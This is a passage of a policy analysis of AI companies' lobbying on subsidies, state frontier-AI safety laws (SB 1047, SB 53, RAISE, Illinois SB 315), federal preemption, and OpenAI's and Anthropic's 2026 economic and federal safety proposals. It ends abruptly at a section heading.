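Supporters of public money usually argue first from national security: if AI matters to military and economic power, the country could lose a great deal when private investors build too little of it. This argument depends on evidence that investors were building too little. But in the letter asking for the tax credit, OpenAI wrote that Stargate was on a path to its full $500 billion commitment "ahead of schedule". A credit would have paid for many data centers that companies were going to build anyway.

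Economists also defend subsidies for investments that benefit people who don't pay for them. OpenAI's internal analysis estimated that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years. But any construction adds to output, and companies already have a reason to invest in what their customers will pay for. The case for a subsidy depends on benefits that companies can't charge for, such as knowledge that spreads to other firms, and OpenAI's estimate doesn't separate these out.

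The argument from scarce power is stronger, but it supports only some of what OpenAI requested. Lehane reported waits of more than two years for critical equipment, and a Midwestern power line that took 13 years to complete. Money for data centers would probably lengthen the waits for equipment, because more developers would be bidding for the same transformers. Helping factories make more transformers, as Lehane also proposed, would address the shortage, and a better grid would be useful even if demand for AI is lower than expected.

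Opponents mostly worry that the public would bear the losses while investors kept the gains. Warren pointed out that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. She also suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the wider economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Her letter shows that OpenAI had many large deals and wanted federal help, but it contains no direct evidence of such a plan. An ambitious company that needed a lot of computing power would have signed similar deals without one.

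Favoritism is a risk mainly with loans, guarantees and share purchases, because officials choose who receives them. A tax credit open to every builder avoids that choice but would still favor AI over other industries. Altman's principle that governments should not "pick winners or losers" is hard to reconcile with a 35% credit for his own industry. OpenAI's richest competitors would also have received the money it asked for, so the request doesn't fit Stigler's motive of keeping rivals out, and a shortage of money explains it better.

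### Public computing and CAISI

The government could instead own the computers. Altman supported this in his November 2025 post, writing that governments might "offtake a lot of computing power and get to decide how to use it", with the gains going to the public. Offtaking means committing to buy what a project produces. This can lower a developer's borrowing costs much as a loan guarantee does, because lenders charge less when a reliable customer has promised to pay, but with offtaking, taxpayers get computing power for their money.

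OpenAI could also have been a supplier. Lehane's letter proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private investors and the government would set up secure data centers for defense and intelligence work. He argued that the government's classified systems needed more chips, which is a real public need. How good a deal it would be depends on the price and whether other companies could bid.

Public computing for researchers would cost less than half the average yearly cost of the guarantee in the example above. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version of the science foundation's pilot would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or a little over $430 million a year. The full version would let universities study AI without depending on gifts from the companies. It would not help much in a race against China, since its budget is tiny next to Stargate's, and it would still need chips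 from Nvidia.

Testing models costs even less. Congress allowed what is now CAISI up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, about 1% of that yearly guarantee cost. The economic case is stronger for this spending than for data centers, because everyone benefits from knowing which models are dangerous, and people would not trust a company's tests of its competitors.

OpenAI wanted CAISI to be "fully resourced" too, but on the conditions that technical data companies share voluntarily be exempt from public records requests and that CAISI guard against "burdensome international regulations". The exemption might persuade companies to share more, but it would make CAISI's work harder for outsiders to check. Lobbying against foreign rules is a job for a trade office, and if CAISI does it for AI companies, it will have trouble convincing anyone that it tests their models impartially.

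## State safety laws and the campaign to override them

No federal law requires AI companies to share their models with CAISI, so it can test only the ones they agree to share. California, New York and Illinois enacted binding rules between September 2025 and July 2026, after California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill. AI companies lobbied on these laws, and several also wanted the federal government to override them.

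### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that passed in August, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to costly modifications of them. Developers would have had to:

- be able to shut down promptly every copy of a model that they controlled
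- write a safety plan, follow it and publish a redacted version
- hold back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model.

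If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

SB 1047 would have let developers release a model without anyone's approval, so it was not a licensing requirement. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, made this point when they called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). But a developer would have had to judge for itself which risks were unreasonable, and a court could later have disagreed.

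### What the companies wanted changed

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta warned that developers would stop releasing open models for fear of being blamed for what other people did with them. The final bill partly addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but developers still had to consider what modified copies might do before releasing a model.

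OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies understand best. He preferred federal policy to "a patchwork of state laws" and warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Leaving California might not have helped a company avoid the bill, because its definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based.

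Kwon also pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that Washington was already acting. Wiener had cited the Republican promise to repeal that order as one reason for California to pass its own law. Trump rescinded the order five months after OpenAI's letter.

Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator described SB 1047 as a ploy by market leaders to keep out competitors, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. But the market leaders did not seem to want the bill. No Big Tech company had publicly supported it, Google opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, and IBM opposed it outright.

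Anthropic was more willing to negotiate, and on July 23 it offered to support the bill if lawmakers made all the changes it requested (Anthropic, 2024). It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning lawsuits over the quality of a company's safety plan before anything had gone wrong. It wanted companies to write their own plans, with the state punishing them for having no plan or for lying about it. After a catastrophe, a developer whose inadequate plan contributed to the harm would share liability, even if someone else misused the model. Anthropic called this liability the core of its proposal.

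| Anthropic's request | The bill that passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish a planned state agency for frontier models | Yes, but an existing agency and a new nine-member board got some of its powers |
| Allow little enforcement before harm | Partly. Penalties became narrower, but the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation |
| Let courts consider the quality of a safety plan when judging a developer's care | Yes |
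| Drop rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Yes |
| Drop cloud companies' duty to check customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | No |
| Remove a vague catch-all category of harm | No |

Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, thought the bill had become weaker. The amendments are clearer evidence of company influence than most of the matches in the 2025 Action Plan, because Anthropic's requests were detailed and the changes came within weeks. But some of its requests overlapped with those of other critics.

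On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, already had a safety plan, so the law would have forced slower rivals to catch up. It would also have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and did not account for whether a system was used in risky settings. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts for advice. The group's leaders included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

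### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Wiener tried again in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), was much narrower than the vetoed bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
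|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | Yes, and the plan had to meet a legal standard of care | Yes, but the developer decides how strict it is |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plan a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Be able to shut models down | Yes | No |
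| Hold back models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No |
| Hire outside auditors | Every year | No, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Check cloud customers | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% to 30% of training compute cost | $1 million |

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, according to BillTrack50's summary of the law. Its full safety duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of each one's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a company whose model cost $1 billion to train could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first harmful violation. SB 53 still requires smaller developers that train equally large models to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, so it partly covers well-funded companies with few customers.

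Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public does not see these summaries. Late in the process, lawmakers removed a requirement to publish the assessments, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also applies based on model size and covers fewer companies because it adds a revenue test. SB 53's lighter duties probably mattered more to him. Wiener could also present the bill as carrying out the advice of Newsom's own experts, as his office did in *What They Are Saying*. Those experts had written favorably about outside evaluations, but lawmakers removed a requirement for such evaluations that they had added in July 2025.

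Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but endorsed SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington" (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). SB 53 is closer to Anthropic's 2024 proposal than SB 1047 was. Companies write their own safety plans, the state punishes them for breaking or misrepresenting those plans, and they have 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had asked. But the law leaves out liability for catastrophes. In 2024 Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. That criticism fairly applies to SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed a year later. A company can legally weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

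OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Two trade groups opposed the bill, and three others, including CCIA, opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, although some may not have had time to respond to the final changes. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the law as a step toward consistency with federal rules.

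### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version without this ban or the original requirement for outside evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the signed version while calling for a federal law. However, a political group partly funded by OpenAI's president campaigned against one of the act's sponsors.

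Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
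|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths that make a risk catastrophic | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Reports of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Optional | Optional | Required |

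Illinois also puts duties on the evaluators, who can face penalties for not meeting them. CSIS worries that this could discourage independent researchers, many of whom work in small organizations. The penalties might also make evaluators more careful, which matters when the company being evaluated pays them. Anthropic writes that it advocated for all three laws.

In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had backed a very different bill in Illinois, SB 3444, which would protect a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This is consistent with the liability protection OpenAI requested in March 2025.

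SB 3444 would have reversed Anthropic's 2024 proposal, which would have made a developer with a poor safety plan more likely to be liable. Under the bill, publishing the reports would have helped protect a developer, and a merely careless one could have escaped liability. Supporters can argue that no company can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and that one lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt it. But without liability, victims or taxpayers would bear most of the losses, much as the public covers a private business's worst outcomes under a loan guarantee.

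### Capture or sensible first steps?

CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". This pattern rests on only a few bills, but RAISE and SB 53 also lost their strictest provisions before they passed. SB 53 states that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice.

Company pressure explains part of this. CSIS reports that outside evaluations faced "fierce opposition" in New York before they disappeared from the bill, and that industry opposition made such requirements fragile in California too. It also cites ratings that suggest existing company practice is a low standard. In one, only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and in another, the best company scored 34% for risk management. A law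 that copies existing practice may not change much.

CSIS itself offers a more sympathetic explanation. The same companies, researchers and civil society groups helped draft the state laws and the EU's Code, so their ideas converged, and once California had passed SB 53, other states could copy a version known to be acceptable. Legislators also had reasons to start with disclosure, since in 2024 nobody knew which safety measures worked best and a detailed rule might have locked in bad ones. Published plans and incident reports could help lawmakers write better rules later, and Illinois has already added audits.

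Even where the laws copy existing practice, they can make it enforceable, which the White House commitments did not. California, for example, can fine a large developer for breaking its published plan. By Carpenter and Moss's measure, capture here looks weak at most, since the rules probably do more good than harm. The loss from company influence could still be large if a catastrophe happens that SB 1047's stricter duties would have prevented. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, but no state or federal authority could have required this.

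### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would not have replaced those laws with federal safety rules. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in the New York Times as too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard instead.

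Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by making it a condition of some federal broadband money, so states could keep their AI laws if they gave up that funding. Many Republican governors and state officials still opposed it. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise to shorten the ban had collapsed the day before and the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

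Three weeks later the AI Action Plan again tied federal funds to state AI rules and asked the Federal Communications Commission to review whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Republicans in Congress then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but that failed too.

### The December 2025 executive order

Trump's order, signed on December 11, 2025, called for a new AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" laws that would put a state's broadband funding at risk.

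The task force can argue that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. The commerce argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, even though most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. A company could also argue that forcing it to publish safety information violates its freedom of speech. That argument might threaten the frontier laws more, since they mostly require disclosure, but governments already require many businesses to disclose risks.

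The order did not stop the states. Hochul signed RAISE later that month, and Illinois followed seven months later. The order may have made some lawmakers more cautious, though New York was already moving toward California's version.

In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

### How much of a patchwork is there?

The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state sets the rule for everyone. People in Texas would live with a law that Californians chose. Fifty states could also produce fifty definitions of a frontier model. In 2024 OpenAI had only one state frontier-model bill to object to, but by March 2025 there were hundreds of AI bills of all kinds.

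The three frontier laws are so far quite similar, however. A developer that writes one safety plan, reports serious incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor every year would meet most of the requirements in all three states. Dealing with different offices, forms and definitions would still cost money, but probably very little compared with training a frontier model. No requirement in the table prevents a developer from obeying all three laws at once.

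The argument that conflicting rules crush startups is weak for state safety laws, because they target the largest companies. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, only three models clearly exceeded 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number may be higher, because outsiders have to estimate these figures and SB 53 also counts computing used after the original training run. The argument is stronger for state laws on uses of AI such as hiring, because those laws can apply to small firms.

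State laws could diverge. Illinois already requires audits that California and New York do not, and a bill in Michigan would cover some cheaper models. So far, though, CSIS has found that state bills become more similar as they advance.

The patchwork argument also supports preemption only when a single national standard replaces the state rules, and that standard could be as strict as the strictest state's. The 2025 moratorium would have ended the inconsistency by removing the rules, so companies that supported it were asking for less regulation as well as more uniform regulation. The main federal proposals of 2026 pair preemption with duties for developers, so the more important question is how strong those duties are.

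## OpenAI's industrial policy paper and Anthropic's economic framework

State safety laws mostly deal with accidents and misuse. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published proposals about the large job losses that their products could cause by working as intended. Both companies want the government to prepare income support, find new sources of tax revenue and give the public a financial stake in AI.

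### OpenAI's ideas

OpenAI published first, on April 6, with a 13-page paper that it introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper has 20 ideas, 11 on sharing economic gains and 9 on safety, and OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarizes each in one line. OpenAI expects "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms the smartest people even when they have AI to help them, and it compared the policies this would require to the New Deal. It also called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which makes it hard to hold the company to any of them.

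The table covers the main economic proposals, as described in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* and OpenAI's summary.

| Proposal | Who would act | Who would pay | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Congress and AI companies | Not settled | Describes what the fund would buy, but not where its money would come from |
| Taxes on capital | Congress | Wealthy investors, profitable companies and firms that automate | Names several kinds of tax but no rates |
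| Access to AI for everyone | Governments | Probably taxpayers | Sets a broad goal |
| Grid expansion | Governments, utilities and data center developers | Data centers for their own energy, taxpayers for incentives | Names some tools, such as incentives for utilities |
| Automatic safety net | Congress and benefit agencies | Taxpayers | Lists the kinds of aid, which would start at "defined thresholds" |
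| Four-day week | Employers and unions | Mostly employers | Gives the hours, the pay and a test of success |

OpenAI argues for changing taxes because automation could shrink wages, which it warned "could erode the tax base" behind programs such as Social Security, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). If a company replaces a worker who earns $100,000 with AI services that cost $40,000, the government loses $15,300 in payroll taxes and about $13,000 in income tax. The company also saves its share of the payroll tax, so its profit rises by about $67,650, and it pays about $14,200 more in corporate tax at the federal rate of 21%. The government ends up with roughly half as much as before, unless the AI company also makes a taxable profit or the worker finds another job.

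The remedy would include higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns", along with taxes on automated labor, according to Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. Taxes on profits would cost OpenAI little while it is losing money, and would affect Google and Microsoft much sooner. The capital gains tax is a greater sacrifice, since OpenAI's investors and employees would owe it when they sold their shares. A tax on automated labor would be hard to draft, because almost any software does work that someone once did by hand.

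OpenAI compared access to AI with literacy and electricity, and wanted free or low-cost options for everyone. If governments paid for that access, some of the money would go to OpenAI. Governments could also provide access through free open-weight models, and OpenAI might then gain nothing.

OpenAI wrote that data centers should "pay their own way on energy" and that taxpayers should not bear commercial losses from new power lines. This position is stricter than its October 2025 request for a 35% federal tax credit for data centers, though it covers only energy. OpenAI still wanted public help, including financial incentives for utilities and easier access to advanced conductors (wires that carry more power), according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026).

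The safety net would expand automatically when signs of disruption crossed a threshold, and shrink when conditions improved. It would include more flexible unemployment benefits, quick cash payments and training vouchers. An automatic trigger means Congress doesn't have to negotiate during a crisis, but the threshold determines who gets help and when.

Employers and unions would also test a 32-hour week at full pay and make it permanent if output did not fall. Keeping output constant while going from 40 hours to 32 requires workers to produce 25% more per hour. An employer with that gain could instead keep the 40-hour week and lay off a fifth of its staff, so whether workers get the shorter week depends heavily on the incentives, which OpenAI left vague.

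### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic (2026) published its Economic Policy Framework in June, together with a proposal for federal safety rules. Anthropic had listed some economic ideas for study the previous October, in *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025). The framework ties its proposals to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs quickly | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain workers | Mostly taxpayers, perhaps with shares from AI companies |
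| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for hard-hit industries, monthly payments once benefits run out, rules to slow displacement | Taxpayers, and employers that have to slow down |
| Higher than past peaks | Lasting income support, and possibly new taxes, a basic income or a sovereign wealth fund | Investors, consumers or AI companies, depending on the tax |

Anthropic's framework is more specific about when the government should act than OpenAI's paper is, although its last threshold is unclear. US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 and roughly 25% in 1933, so a country with 18% unemployment might or might not qualify. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work or taken worse jobs. Anthropic acknowledges this and wants officials to watch wages, labor force participation and workers' share of national income too.

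Anthropic's steps for a normal economy include wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. If someone went from $70,000 to $50,000 and the insurance covered half the gap, it would pay $10,000 a year for a limited time. Anthropic cites American evidence that such a program can pay for itself through higher employment, along with less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. It also warns that tax credits for retaining workers can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. OpenAI's ideas would be easier to assess if it had also published the evidence for and against them.

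The investment accounts would build on those that the federal government now opens for newborns. Anthropic wants to extend the accounts to adults, starting with young workers and people in exposed occupations. It also wants the accounts to be able to hold shares in AI companies, since they can currently hold only index funds, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. A deposit of $1,000 that earns 5% a year grows to only about $2,400 in 18 years.

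At 10% unemployment, Anthropic would support "regulations and incentives at the firm level that manage the pace of displacement". This is an unusual position for an AI company, since slower automation would presumably reduce its sales. Anthropic argues that the rules would have to cover the whole field, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. It does not explain whether they would limit layoffs, AI use or something else.

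For the worst scenario, Anthropic lists possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, with AI use measured by computing, revenue or tokens (the pieces of text that models process). A tax on tokens would be simpler to collect than one on automated labor, and AI companies would owe it even if they made a loss. But it would tax a nurse who uses AI to save time on paperwork at the same rate as a firm that uses it to cut staff.

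The headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) goes too far. Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for this scenario, although it promised to pay its "fair share". It also committed $200 million to research on economic policy and $150 million to a fellowship program. Income support would cost far more. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and paying each of them $450 a week would use up the combined $350 million in about eight hours. How much Anthropic would contribute therefore depends on taxes it has not yet endorsed.

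Both companies recommend collecting better information now, before a crisis. Anthropic wants the government to require AI developers, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. It wants a small government unit to watch for early signs of trouble. The company also recommends modernizing the computer systems for unemployment insurance, which were overwhelmed in many states during the pandemic.

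### What a public wealth fund could pay

OpenAI's fund would invest in both AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to decide how to "seed" the fund. Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. In July 2026 he was suggesting a simpler idea, that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking 50%.

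To compare these plans, suppose that:

- the companies taking part are worth $5 trillion in all, and that value stays constant
- the fund pays out 5% of its value each year
- 320 million citizens share the money equally

A 5% stake would then be worth $250 billion and pay out $12.5 billion a year, or $39 per person.

| Plan | Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
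| 5% from each company | 5% | $250 billion | $39 |
| Altman's 2.5% levy, after ten years | About 22% | $1.1 trillion | $175 |
| Sanders's plan | 50% | $2.5 trillion | $391 |

The levy adds up to less than 25% because each year's new shares slightly dilute the ones the fund already holds.

Alaska's Permanent Fund, the usual model, will pay each eligible resident $1,200 in 2026. It holds $91 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $120,000 per resident, while even Sanders's fund would hold under $8,000 per citizen. Paying every American $1,200 a year would take a fund of about $7.7 trillion. If that fund were made up of 5% stakes in the companies, they would have to be worth about $154 trillion in total, far more than the entire US stock market.

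So a 5% stake could not replace lost wages unless AI companies became many times more valuable. If a company paid out all its profits, the stake would bring in about 4% of pre-tax profits after the 21% corporate tax, about as much as raising the tax rate to 25%. Unlike with a tax, though, the government could raise money before a company made any profit, by selling its shares.

Owning shares is also a kind of insurance. If AI replaces a lot of workers, AI companies will probably be worth more, and the fund would pay the most when people needed it most. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund would shrink, but fewer people would have lost their jobs to AI. The insurance would fail if AI displaced workers but competition kept developers' profits low, because the gains would go to other firms and their customers. OpenAI's plan to buy shares in firms that use AI would partly cover that case.

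### What lawmakers took up

The wealth fund has attracted far more political interest than any other proposal in the two documents. Altman first raised the idea of public equity with Trump in 2025 and raised it again with senior officials in the spring of 2026, according to reporting cited in Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. Trump said in June that his team would "look into" giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks.

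Sanders released the text of his bill on June 18. It would use the fund for dividends, housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, giving it direct influence over company decisions (PYMNTS, *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*). In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies hand over half their stock (Schena, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026). Vice President Vance also indicated that month that the White House would support owning stock in AI companies.

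Altman may have offered a 5% stake partly to avoid something like Sanders's 50%. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the smaller stake would cost the company about $43 billion, according to Black Engineer's *America's New AI and Quantum Tech Strategy*. It would cost Google several times more, since much of Google's value comes from search and advertising. It was unclear whether any other company would agree.

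The publisher Steve Forbes warned that government ownership could bring the same favoritism that critics see in the government's other shareholdings. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, asked who would choose the companies and what would happen if their shares fell. He also noted at the end of July that no rule would direct income from such shares to displaced workers, and that the administration had made little progress on the national fund Trump had floated in February 2025.

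There is little sign that either company has lobbied hard for the rest of the proposals. OpenAI collected more than 400 responses to its paper by June 9, offered research grants and opened a space in Washington for discussions. Anthropic's main follow-up was its research fund. According to Anthropic's *Economic Research*, the fund's topics include worker stakes in AI growth. Neither company appears to have campaigned for higher capital gains taxes.

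### Critics and defenders

That lack of follow-up matters to the best-known criticism of OpenAI's paper, which appears in Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said such large changes would not happen by themselves and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thought OpenAI should put the industry's political money behind its ideas. Instead, the group partly funded by OpenAI's president was campaigning against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Leicht's charge fits the tax and safety-net proposals fairly well, but it fits the wealth fund less well because Altman took that idea to the White House.

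Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, described the paper as marketing copy in the form of policy. For example, he found no stated role for government in the proposal to help workers start businesses by letting AI handle their overhead. He also argued that the wealth fund would in effect enroll every citizen in an AI mutual fund and tie social programs to the industry's success. Citizens who depended on the dividend might then oppose safety rules that lowered share prices. This is a drawback of the insurance described above, though a dividend of $39 a year would not sway many voters.

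In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Salvaggio and Nemitz (2026) both pointed out that OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, even though the bill contained audits and incident reports like those in OpenAI's new paper. Salvaggio allowed that OpenAI may have objected to a state writing the rules. Nemitz, a former European Commission official, said that the New Deal imposed binding duties on companies, while OpenAI mostly proposed cooperation and incentives. He also noted that OpenAI's paper does not call for data centers to disclose their energy use, which the public would need to know to tell whether they are paying their own way.

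Other readers were more favorable. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, called the paper a "real improvement" on its earlier ones. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, agreed with OpenAI that governments were behind, but did not want the conversation it had started to end with it. Gardels defended OpenAI for filling a gap left by politicians, but warned readers to expect self-interest.

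The basic defense of these papers is that companies should say what disruption they expect, because they see new models before anyone else. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately expected large job losses and said nothing, governments would have less time to prepare. OpenAI even named itself among the firms that might receive most of the gains. But predicting that AI will transform the economy also appeals to investors, so the warning alone is weak evidence that the companies are being candid. Neither company gave a probability for mass unemployment, and Anthropic wrote that it could not say how much displacement to expect.

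Data would help more than predictions. Anthropic already publishes figures on which occupations use Claude, and its proposed reporting requirement would make competitors disclose comparable information. Outsiders could then compare the companies' warnings with what is happening to jobs. Congress could pass such a requirement without first settling who should own or tax the industry.

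## The federal safety rules OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

OpenAI published a proposal for federal safety rules on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic published its own on June 10, along with its economic framework. Both companies asked Congress to require risk testing, outside reviews and incident reports, although OpenAI had opposed a California bill with similar requirements in 2024. They disagreed about whether the government should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market and how much power the states should lose in exchange for a federal law.

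### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on June 2, the day Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. The company wanted Congress to write the rules shared by California, New York and Illinois into federal law, and then override state laws on the same risks. It called this "reverse federalism", because the states would develop the rules before Washington adopted them.

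Companies would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, secure unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed the rules. OpenAI described these requirements as an emerging consensus, but of the three states' laws only Illinois's included audits, and the governor had not yet signed it, so OpenAI was accepting the strictest state's rule on audits.

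States would keep control of matters such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. In July, Lehane (2026) explained in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* what OpenAI wanted from states until Congress acted. The core elements of state laws would be safety plans with published risk assessments, incident reports, and audits. He left out whistleblower protection, which California and Illinois have enacted, though he wanted it in a federal law. He also thought states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Federal testing was voluntary, so no public body could have required a test before then.

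OpenAI's plan for federal testing depends on CAISI. The company wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI is ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend changes. CAISI would have no power to "approve or block deployments". If it missed a legal deadline, even if the cause was a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

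OpenAI's proposal put it somewhat at odds with the White House. Trump's order gave the leading role to the National Security Agency, while OpenAI wanted a civilian body to lead, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

OpenAI also wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors". Two months earlier, it had reportedly backed SB 3444, the Illinois bill on liability for catastrophes. The positions may be compatible, because the bill's protection was conditional and so arguably not "blanket".

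### What a test without a veto can do

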